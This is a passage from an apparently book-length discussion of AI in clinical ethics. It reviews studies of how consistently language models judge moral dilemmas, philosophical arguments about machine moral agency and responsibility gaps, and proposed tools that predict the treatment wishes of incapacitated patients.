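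The models did poorly at first. Gemini matched the majority in 22 of the 44 cases, for a kappa of 0, and ChatGPT did best with 27 matches and a kappa of 0.32. The physicians had a kappa of 0.77 among themselves and the models had 0.73, so the models agreed with each other almost as much as the physicians did, while often disagreeing with the physicians. A clinician who checks one model against another may therefore learn very little, and the 79% agreement in the audit of 60 dilemmas does not show that doctors would have agreed too.

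The team then revised the prompts until the results stopped improving. Agreement with the physicians' majority rose to a kappa between 0.73 and 0.82, about the same as agreement among the physicians.

One of their cases makes this success look less impressive. Rachel, aged nine, breaks her elbow at school and needs an operation that can wait. Gemini first answered that the surgeon could proceed because surgery was in her best interest. When the question was reworded to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini answered no, because a parent or guardian had to consent. The new wording practically supplied the consideration missing from the first answer, and a doctor who knew to ask about consent would have had little need for the advice.

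The researchers also measured the improvement on the same 44 cases they had used to refine the prompts. The higher figures show that suitable wording can make a model agree with a group of doctors whose answers are already known, but they don't show how the model will answer a new case.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Someone who judges a case on its merits should reach the same verdict however the question is put. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether models and people do this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study that used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, and a second that included 490 people.

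When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, models usually favoured doing nothing over acting. People have this omission bias too, but it was stronger in the models. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" recommended the opposite course. People did not show this bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic cases.

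A doctor could easily miss this. If she asks such a model whether the team should withdraw the man's ventilator, it might answer no and explain why thoughtfully, yet it might have done the same had she asked whether to keep him on it. The same tendency makes the audit of 60 dilemmas harder to interpret, because the audit asked each question in only one direction. Llama-3-8B answered yes 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the other models. Its lower rate may reflect a more cautious view of the cases or just a habit of answering no.

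Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about how far models share human moral judgements did not hold, because the way researchers had presented the options distorted the results.

Irrelevant content is a more realistic worry than labels because a patient's record is full of it. Zhu and Lazar cite research which found that unrelated emotional text could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticised the field for relying on scenarios in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter. Zhu and Lazar report that models in that study reasoned at a human level or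 better under favourable conditions, but that morally irrelevant factors could change their judgements.

Newer models may handle distractions better. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 short cases and added a brief emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the added material. Software scored how close the lists were in meaning. The scores averaged 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but seemingly not what the features were about.

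These results are encouraging, but they do not overturn the earlier ones. The earlier tests mostly found shifts in verdicts, and a model can list the same considerations twice but weigh them differently. The similarity score may also be too coarse to register a small but important change. If a model dropped the nurse's note from a list of ten features, the other nine would still match. The cases were still short vignettes, whereas in a ten-day intensive care record a model must find the one remark that matters.

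### Whether models rank values consistently

Weighing values against each other requires ranking them, at least for the case at hand. Suppose a model rates injuring a stranger as worse than betraying a friend, betraying a friend as worse than desecrating a temple, and desecrating a temple as worse than injuring a stranger. It might defend each judgement well, but no ranking of the three wrongs is consistent with all three judgements.

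Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such circles. They used short descriptions of acts that violate one of seven values: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of the 21 pairs of values, the model had to choose the worse act. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the two acts in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models, or 60 in all. They measured the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of relying on a single answer.

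They then applied three tests. The most lenient required a single ranking to match the model's more probable choice in every pair, and 60% of the sets passed. A stricter version required the model to give the choice that fit the ranking a probability of at least 90%, and 13% passed. The third allowed a model to switch between several rankings, as a person torn between two outlooks might, and 22% passed.

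The 60% is far above chance and shows that the models' choices had some structure. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, while the 21 two-way choices between them can turn out in 2,097,152 ways, so coin tosses would pass the lenient test only about once in 416 attempts.

But much of that structure was fragile. Swapping which act came first changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst, then second from the bottom after the swap. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the lenient test in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in six.

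Averages concealed these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a sensible ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do in similar experiments. But the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok did not match their rankings in any single set. Reporting only averages can therefore make a model appear to have settled values that it does not apply in any particular case, such as a decision about one patient.

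People are not perfectly consistent either. Earlier research found that human moral choices generally fit a ranking, allowing for some variation, but the order in which people read two scenarios can change their judgements. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether this effect is larger in models than in people.

Their method also required the model to answer before reasoning, so they switched reasoning off. They had to leave out Claude because Anthropic does not release the probabilities the method needs. Models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions, and the experiment could not test whether they are also more consistent about values.

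### What a failed test proves

Haas and colleagues think current tests do not prove that AI models are morally competent. Zhu and Lazar answer that recent papers have overstated the empirical evidence of failure. They think models can identify the morally relevant facts of a case, turn them into considerations and weigh them reasonably, at least in structured dilemmas.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons, which is what Haas and colleagues mean by competence. They also acknowledge that checklists cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations listed before it. The two sides disagree about how to interpret a poor result. A sceptic takes it as a sign that the model lacks the ability, while Zhu and Lazar suspect that the test failed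 to elicit it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single success or failure does not settle whether an ability is present. Cognitive scientists have long faced the same difficulty when studying people. An exhausted doctor who forgets to ask about consent, for example, still understands consent. The book also warns against holding models to standards that humans would not meet, and against comparisons in which people receive instructions and practice trials but models do not.

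Omission bias and sensitivity to order are human failings too, so they cannot by themselves show that models lack something people have. This defence is weaker for the habit of answering no, because people facing the same dilemmas did not have it.

The defence that an unlucky phrasing suppressed a model's competence matters less to a patient, who still gets bad advice. Competence is important mainly in cases unlike any the model has handled, where a record of acceptable answers is a poor guide to the next one. Intensive care produces many such cases because families and illnesses combine in ways that no set of vignettes anticipates.

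The tests also do not cover the newest models, which adds to the uncertainty. The most recent flagship models tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released newer ones. These may not have some of the biases found in models from GPT-4o's generation, but the *MoReBench* scores give little reason to assume that moral reasoning improves automatically with each release.

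Haas and colleagues call for tests that try to disprove a model's apparent competence as well as tests that try to confirm it. In the case of the man on the ventilator, a tester might add that he had once said he would rather die than live unable to speak, and see whether the advice moved towards withdrawing treatment. She might then return to the original case, change only the name of the ward or the order of the options, and see whether the advice stayed the same. A model that always recommended continuing treatment would pass the second check but fail the first.

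A hospital could run a simple version of this test on its own past cases before letting any doctor rely on a system. It would ask about each case twice, once whether to withdraw treatment and once whether to continue it, and count how often the two answers contradicted each other.

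## Whether a moral decision needs someone who can answer for it

An AI system could pass every test of its moral reasoning and still give the wrong recommendation about a man on a ventilator. If his doctors followed it and he died, his daughter would want someone to explain the decision, admit the mistake and do something about it. Many people think moral decisions should stay with humans because only a human can answer for them in this way. Their argument holds only if an AI system cannot be responsible for what it decides and a person can be responsible for a decision only by making it.

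### Why sceptics deny that machines are moral agents

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks a moral agent has to be able to feel. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, borrows the zombie of philosophy, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Her argument that neither zombies nor algorithms are moral agents runs roughly as follows:

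1. A moral agent governs itself by reasons and is answerable to others for what it does.
2. To act on a moral reason, such as the fact that something would hurt someone, an agent has to care about it and know what being hurt is like.
3. Only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can do that.
4. We have too little evidence to think that algorithms are sentient.
5. We should therefore not treat them as moral agents.

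If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. But Véliz doubts that her pain is the reason it moves if it has never felt pain itself.

Part of this argument is out of date. Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it, which is true of software that sorts job applications. But a doctor can now tell a language model that it has overlooked the patient's religion, and the model may well revise its recommendation and explain the change. Véliz could reply that a moral zombie would do the same, but her argument would then depend almost entirely on sentience. She admits that she cannot prove algorithms feel nothing, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they feel something.

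She also argues that intelligence does not produce moral agency, citing psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments without feeling remorse or sympathy. But courts convict psychopaths, and we often hold people responsible if they understand a rule and can follow it, whatever they feel about it.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks machines cannot stand behind a moral judgement. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car crash. If doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in reduced health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give, follows it and sleeps well.

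Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, although it would be sensible to use an app to work out mortgage payments. Anyone competent can do that calculation for someone else, but the decision about Zack belongs to Adam, and any remorse will be about what Adam did. Sparrow also thinks the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can stand behind her words, because her life shows that she understands what is at stake. A machine has no such life and cannot feel remorse, so it can advise Adam only as a book can.

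Adam would look just as shallow if he had telephoned the ethicists and done as they said, so the example mainly counts against moral deference in general. The point about remorse, however, applies specifically to machines. *The Testimony Gap* (2025), by Sparrow and colleagues, extends it from advice to statements of fact. It argues that telling someone something means accepting responsibility for its truth, so a machine that cannot be responsible cannot, strictly speaking, tell anyone anything. If the doctor reads in a language model's summary that the man on the ventilator never discussed his wishes, nobody has given her their word that this is true.

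For both philosophers, today's systems are not moral agents, and higher scores on tests of moral reasoning would not make them so.

### Accounts that ask for less

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders dropped the requirement for a mind. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count something as an agent if it has three features:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to its surroundings by changing its state.
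- *Autonomy*: it can also change its state without outside stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system has these features depends on the level of detail used to describe it. Most language models stop learning before they reach users, so an engineer who examines one finds fixed rules. A doctor who sees only the conversation finds a system that answers differently after she corrects it. The same model may therefore count as adaptable for the doctor but not for the engineer.

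On this account, a moral agent is an agent whose actions can do good or evil. It is good if all its actions respect some threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is never to recommend withdrawing treatment against a patient's recorded wishes. A system that made that recommendation once in 10,000 cases would be evil, and the hospital would have grounds to repair or remove it.

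But Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate being a moral agent from being responsible. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent just means we can hold it responsible for its moral actions. The dispute is partly about how to define "moral agent", and Floridi and Sanders's wider definition does not help the daughter, because an agent that is not responsible cannot answer to her.

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, asks more of a machine than Floridi and Sanders do, but does not ask it to feel. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with corporations, which also pursue goals and are not human beings. He proposes three conditions for holding any entity responsible:

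- It can judge what is right and wrong and act on those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to judge its options, or reasonable access to it.
- It has control over which option it takes.

List thinks a well-organised company can meet all three. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can give moral reasons against its actions and get reasons in reply. He sees no objection in principle to an AI system doing the same, but in 2021 he did not claim that any existing system could.

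Current language models come closer, since they answer moral challenges fluently. But the tests described earlier found that several models changed their verdicts because someone relabelled the options, and a model that does this is not responding to reasons. An AI that advises on ventilators may also fail the information condition if nobody entered what the patient told his nurse, and the control condition if it can only display text. A current system could therefore fail List's conditions because of problems that engineers might one day fix.

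The comparison with companies also challenges Véliz's view, because people hold a hospital trust responsible even though it has no feelings of its own. She could answer that a trust contains people who feel and can be ashamed of what it did, whereas an AI system contains nobody. That seems a real difference, and it explains why a hospital's apology can mean something.

### The responsibility gap

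If the machine is not responsible, it may seem obvious that its makers or users are. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes they are not. The argument, as List presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does.
2. This is fair only if they could predict and control its behaviour.
3. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither of them could predict.
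4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it does.

Matthias thought society would have to either accept this gap or stop using such machines, and he considered stopping unrealistic. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents (2008)*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, raises the same problem by asking whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible.

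Sparrow had applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon attacks people it should have spared, the weapon itself cannot be punished. Punishing the officer who sent it is unfair if he had no control over its choice of target, but punishing nobody is unfair to the people such weapons may kill. Sparrow concluded that, for the foreseeable future, using these weapons would wrong either the officer or the potential victims. In a hospital, the doctor who switched the system on would be in the officer's position, and the patient would be in the position of the potential victims.

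List adopts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which requires both that nobody is responsible for a harm and that a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. If lightning cuts the power to a ventilator and the patient dies, the death may be nobody's fault, but it isn't a responsibility gap because it wasn't the result of anyone's decision.

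The weakest premise is the one about prediction. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, and the earlier example of 1,000 patients shows why. A hospital that lets the machine decide can expect about 60 bad decisions, though it cannot tell which patients will suffer them. It has knowingly accepted those 60 and can explain that it did so because its doctors would have made 120.

That explanation makes the hospital answerable for its policy, but not guilty. If the managers were careful and the machine was better, they did nothing wrong, whereas a doctor who made one of the same 60 decisions through carelessness would have done something wrong. This still leaves a gap, though a narrower one than Matthias described, because some families will have nobody to blame for a harm that would have been a wrong if a doctor had caused it through carelessness. Some families would also have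 nobody to blame if doctors made the decisions, because many of the doctors' 120 bad decisions would be honest mistakes.

### Ways to fill it

One reply is to assign responsibility in advance. List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative has taken on full responsibility for it, backed by money or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to someone plausibly fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding them responsible. For example, a hospital could get a junior doctor to sign a form accepting responsibility for everything its software does, but her signature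 would not make the software's errors her fault.

Responsibility can also be shared. List distinguishes people who operate a system, people who authorise its use and people who design it. For the man on the ventilator, these might be the doctor who carried out the recommendation, the hospital that bought the software and the company that wrote it. Each can be responsible for its own part, but List warns that these partial responsibilities may not add up to full responsibility for the outcome. His example from before AI is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

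List's solution for the ferry is to hold the company responsible as well as the people in it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* describes a similar view in medicine, that the British state and the National Health Service (NHS) are culpable for knowingly giving patients contaminated blood products and covering this up, beyond whatever blame individual officials deserve. A hospital could be responsible in the same way for how it uses AI. It can pay compensation and change its procedures even ten years later, when the doctor on duty may have left.

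Medical teams have long shared responsibility, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that an opaque AI system differs from a human team member. Each person in an ordinary team can, in principle, explain what they contributed, and the others can question it. With an opaque system, nobody may be able to reconstruct why it produced the recommendation everyone relied on. List reports a partial remedy, an "ethical black box" that would record a system's inputs and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. It would help investigators discover, for example, that the summary had left out the nurse's note, but even a complete record might not give a family an explanation they could follow.

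The most modest reply is to require only *explanation and compensation*. Under strict liability, which already applies in the food industry, owners or operators must pay for harm even if they were not at fault. List suggests strict liability for systems that cannot be responsible themselves, and expects it to encourage safer design. The daughter would get money without a long search for a culprit, but she would not get an admission of wrongdoing, which would be false if nobody did wrong.

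### Danaher's defence of some gaps

John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, argued in 2022 that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. Many moral choices are tragic because every option leaves someone with a legitimate complaint. He says people cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by making it and living with the guilt, or by passing it to someone else, who then bears the guilt. Giving the choice to a machine reduces that burden because a machine feels no guilt, but only if we do not then look for a person to blame.

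Letting a machine decide who gets the last intensive care bed could be a kindness to the doctor. If two patients needed the bed, a doctor who chose between them could blame herself for years, even though either choice was defensible. If a machine chose, the decision would be no worse for the family of the patient who didn't get the bed, and the doctor would be spared the guilt.

Danaher's argument does not cover ordinary mistakes. If the system recommended withdrawal because its summary omitted what the patient had told a nurse, the decision was badly informed rather than tragic, and somebody should find out why. Hospitals would also have an incentive to describe their mistakes as tragic choices, so even a hospital that accepted Danaher's argument would need someone to investigate whether a decision was a tragic choice or a mistake. Even when his argument gives a reason not to blame anyone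 for a hard choice, it does not justify leaving the family without an explanation.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody can fairly be blamed for an automated system's failure, institutions often blame somebody anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

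A clinician can end up in this position whether she follows a system or overrides it. Critics will ask why she didn't check a bad recommendation that she followed, or why she overrode a good one from a system with a better record than hers. In the example of 1,000 patients, she would make fewer bad decisions by always following the system than by always overriding it, but she would have some to answer for either way.

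A clinician may also find it harder to defend overriding the system, because the record will contain a clear recommendation that she rejected. Omeljančiuk and colleagues note that a hospital can discourage overrides even when the system allows them, since they take extra time and may require more tests. They describe clinicians who remain fully accountable after losing the power to decide, and argue that it makes no sense to hold people accountable for the consequences of a recommendation they cannot decline. Yet they also report that most clinicians and patients want clinicians to remain accountable for AI's errors.

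Sparrow wrote in 2021 that if a machine encounters a moral problem its designers and users could not anticipate, one or both of them will become responsible for whatever it does. He is not comfortable with this solution, and he thinks that where the stakes are high, it may be a strong reason not to use the machine.

### Choosing from one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when AI narrows their choices. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. In every video the drone got into difficulty, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions shown on the screen or reject them all.

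Some participants could choose any of the six actions. For others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one. A correct action was always among those left in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

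People with one option felt significantly less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. People with one option also felt they had less causal influence on the crash and understood it less well. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The abstract reports the same for the AI's responsibility, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

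The one-option group also made better and faster decisions in the first nine rounds. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not measurably improve accuracy. The AI's help therefore improved results only when it offered a single option, which was also when people felt less responsible. They could reject that option but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, provided a meaningful choice remains. But in the tenth round, when nobody in any group could have prevented the crash, people with two options felt more responsible for it than people with one. An illusory choice was apparently enough to make them accept more of the blame. A hospital that wanted its doctors to do the same could leave a second button on the screen, even if it was useless. Faas and colleagues themselves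 warn against such "pseudo-choices".

The experiment measured feelings, which can be mistaken. The participants were not trained supervisors, no real drone crashed, and doctors may feel a responsibility for patients that nobody feels for a simulated parcel. Faas and colleagues also worry that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because they rated it as responsible. But the statement they rated, "the system was responsible for the crash", does not mention morality. Someone could agree with it and mean only that the system caused the crash, as ice might on a winter road.

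### Owning a decision without making it

A person can answer for a decision she did not make. A senior doctor answers for a junior colleague's treatment of a patient she never saw. In the NHS liver scheme, an algorithm picks the patient, but patients can complain to the organisation that chose the goal and the formula.

If a moral decision needs someone who can answer for it, then someone must own it and be ready to explain it, accept fair criticism and put things right, but it doesn't follow that a human must make every such decision. To avoid taking the blame for failures beyond their control, the owner needs the power to change or stop the system, knowledge of how often it fails, and the means to compensate people. For most failures of a ventilator adviser, the owner should therefore be the hospital's leadership and the manufacturer, not the doctor on the night shift. The doctor should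 answer for what she could see and do, for instance if she ignored the daughter's account of what the patient had said about his brother's coma.

Answering for some decisions takes more than answering for the policy behind them. A patient who misses out on a liver can learn how the scheme ranked her and why the committee chose that formula. The daughter of a patient taken off a ventilator would reasonably expect to hear more than that the system makes a good decision for 94% of patients. She would want to know why withdrawal was right for her father, and nobody can honestly tell her unless they have examined the reasons in his case. They should do this before anyone turns off the ventilator, while they can still refuse, because his death cannot be undone.

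An owner who does all that has come close to making the decision herself. But the requirement comes from her having to be able to explain the decision, and it would be weaker if the hospital could reverse the decision the next day. By Daniel Susskind's test, the requirement is also partly based on outcomes, and would no longer apply if machines explained better. Someone would still need to vouch for the machine's explanation and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Unlike the arguments from solidarity and right reasons, this does not require a human to have made the decision.

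A hospital could apply this by naming an owner before it uses a system, and by telling her how many bad decisions the system is expected to make. If nobody with the power to switch the system off will accept the role on those terms, the hospital should not pass the role to the doctor on duty.

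## Deciding for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Whether it is right to withdraw treatment from the man on the ventilator depends largely on what he would have wanted, but he left no instructions. Researchers have proposed two kinds of software to estimate the wishes of patients like him, one based on surveys of similar people and the other on the patient's own writings and records.

### How doctors and families decide now

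Doctors look first for an advance directive, a document in which a patient has recorded what treatment she would want if she became unable to decide. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write one, and that those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in. Even when patients have stated their preferences, the orders in their medical records may not match. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the two agreed only 30.2% of the time.

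If there is no directive, a surrogate usually decides. If the patient has not named one, most American states follow a fixed order of relatives. The surrogate is supposed to use *substituted judgment*, choosing as the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough to do that, the surrogate usually follows the *best-interests standard*, choosing whatever would be best for the patient.

Substituted judgment requires the man's daughter to set aside both what she wants for him and what she would want in his place. Many surrogates don't do this. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

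### How often surrogates are right

To test surrogates, researchers describe an imaginary situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask a patient what treatment she would want. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not help.

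A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar median of 71%, with figures ranging from 33% to 100%. It also includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences did much better. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, concludes from other research that neither conversations nor formal planning easily improves accuracy.

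Prince and colleagues' claim that surrogates do no better than chance is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But a coin toss is a weak comparison when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates correctly predicted whether 192 of 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug, but guessing "yes" every time would have been right for 195. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was never above 0.18.

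Surrogates who are unsure what a patient would want may fall back on their own values, which can differ from the patient's. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of relatives counted prolonging life among their priorities, compared with 37.2% of patients. Patients put more weight on independence in daily life. If such relatives went by their own values, they would tend to ask for more treatment than the patient wanted.

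### Predicting from similar people

A year after their review, the same three researchers tested a rule that used only a patient's medical situation (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, 2007). The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. They based the rule on surveys, including one in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicted patients' wishes correctly 78.5% of the time, and surrogates did so 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than most.

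If the man on the ventilator has a 2% chance of waking with those abilities, the rule predicts that he would want to continue treatment. Surveys can show how small a chance of recovery many people would want treatment for, but not what he would have chosen.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014, the *Patient Preference Predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about what treatment they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as their age, gender, education and religion, along with their values and experiences. They would use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which answers. Doctors would then enter a patient's details and situation, and the model would estimate the probability that the patient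 would want a particular treatment.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of a patient preference predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added more about personal preferences. All three predicted these wishes more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

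This is an advance on a hypothetical tool, but how impressive it is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, for example, always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time. The test also compared the models' predictions with survey answers, and a person who is actually ill may feel differently. Prince and colleagues cite a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

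Biased data are another problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that ignored ethnicity might wrongly predict that many of these patients would refuse resuscitation. But a model that used ethnicity could make different predictions for two patients who were otherwise alike. It might also mistake a patient's distrust of doctors for a settled view about how she wants to die.

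### What 70% means for 100 patients

Suppose that 70% of patients like the man on the ventilator would refuse further ventilation. A hospital that followed the majority would withdraw it from all 100 such patients, against the wishes of 30. Surrogates who were right 68% of the time would go against the wishes of 32. The two methods would make almost the same number of mistakes, but the hospital's would all be withdrawing ventilation from patients who wanted it, while surrogates could also continue it for patients who didn't.

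If surrogates are wrong 32% of the time whatever the patient wants, they will continue ventilation for about 22 of the 70 patients who would refuse it and stop it for about 10 of the 30 who would want it.

| Method | Ventilated against their wishes | Taken off against their wishes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the majority | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Asking surrogates | 22 | 10 | 32 |

Asking surrogates therefore prevents about 20 unwanted deaths but also keeps 22 people on a ventilator they would have refused. If an unwanted death is more than about 1.1 times as bad as unwanted ventilation, surrogates are the better choice, even though they make more mistakes. Most people would probably consider an unwanted death much worse, partly because doctors can still stop ventilation later.

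The hospital could also combine the prediction with the daughter's judgment. Surrogates would say "stop" for about 48 of the 70 patients who would refuse treatment and 10 of the 30 who would not. So if the man's daughter says "stop", the chance that he would refuse rises from 70% to 83%. If she says "continue", it falls to 52%. The prediction is therefore useful support for her if she says "stop", but it gives doctors almost no reason to overrule her if she says "continue".

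### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics of the original predictor objected that it would treat a patient as a member of a group. In response, the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed the *Personalised Patient Preference Predictor*, an existing language model trained further on material from or about one person, which could include emails, social media posts, medical records, questionnaires and recorded conversations with doctors. The model would predict what that person would want, and could give reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and colleagues imagine the model citing a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who was unable to communicate after a stroke.

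Marchegiani objects that people could read such evidence themselves, and John's family could indeed read his email. But they would have to know it exists, and it might be one of 20,000. Software that found the email and showed it to them would be valuable even if it predicted nothing. They could then consider whether John meant it and whether he still felt that way decades later.

Where there is no such email, the model has to infer John's wishes from less relevant material. That material may be misleading, because people often present a flattering version of themselves online. The model's answer might also depend on how the question was worded, as in the tests of moral reasoning. Or the model might reproduce opinions that were common in its original training data, which would make it a population predictor that sounded like John.

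Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, could learn someone's preferences from a sample of their choices between treatments. It predicted other choices correctly about 70% of the time in two experiments. In another, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describe the preference data in such work as homogeneous and say it remains unclear whether models can predict how individuals differ, which is the purpose of a personalised predictor.

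Earp and colleagues also point to a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind simulated 1,052 people based on two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Because that figure is relative to people's own consistency, the share of answers matched would be lower than 85% if people changed some of their answers. If they repeated 80% of them, for example, the simulations would have matched 68%, the same figure as for surrogates. The survey covered general social attitudes, not life support.

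Testing a predictor on real patients is even harder. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is developing models based on data that Harborview, a Seattle hospital, already collects, such as injury severity and previous medical choices. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, he can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. He aims for about two-thirds accuracy. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* warns that hindsight bias affects interviews with survivors, and that only a minority regret their treatment, so such a test could favour a model that nearly always predicts that patients want treatment.

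*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital has adopted either kind of predictor for real patients in the 18 years since the original proposal. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

Some critics think that relying on even a perfectly accurate predictor would fail to respect a patient's autonomy. A doctor who chose a treatment by tossing a coin would not be respecting the patient, even if it happened to be the treatment she would have chosen. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss models, argued that respecting a patient means understanding and applying her own reasoning, which requires knowing her as a person.

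Earp and colleagues reply that we can respect a wish without understanding it. If we know that Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, we can act on that whatever his reasons. This argument is convincing if Grandpa stated the wish himself, but less so if it was predicted, because his reasons affect whether the wish still applies. If he wanted to spare his wife years of caring for him, and she has since died, he might now choose differently.

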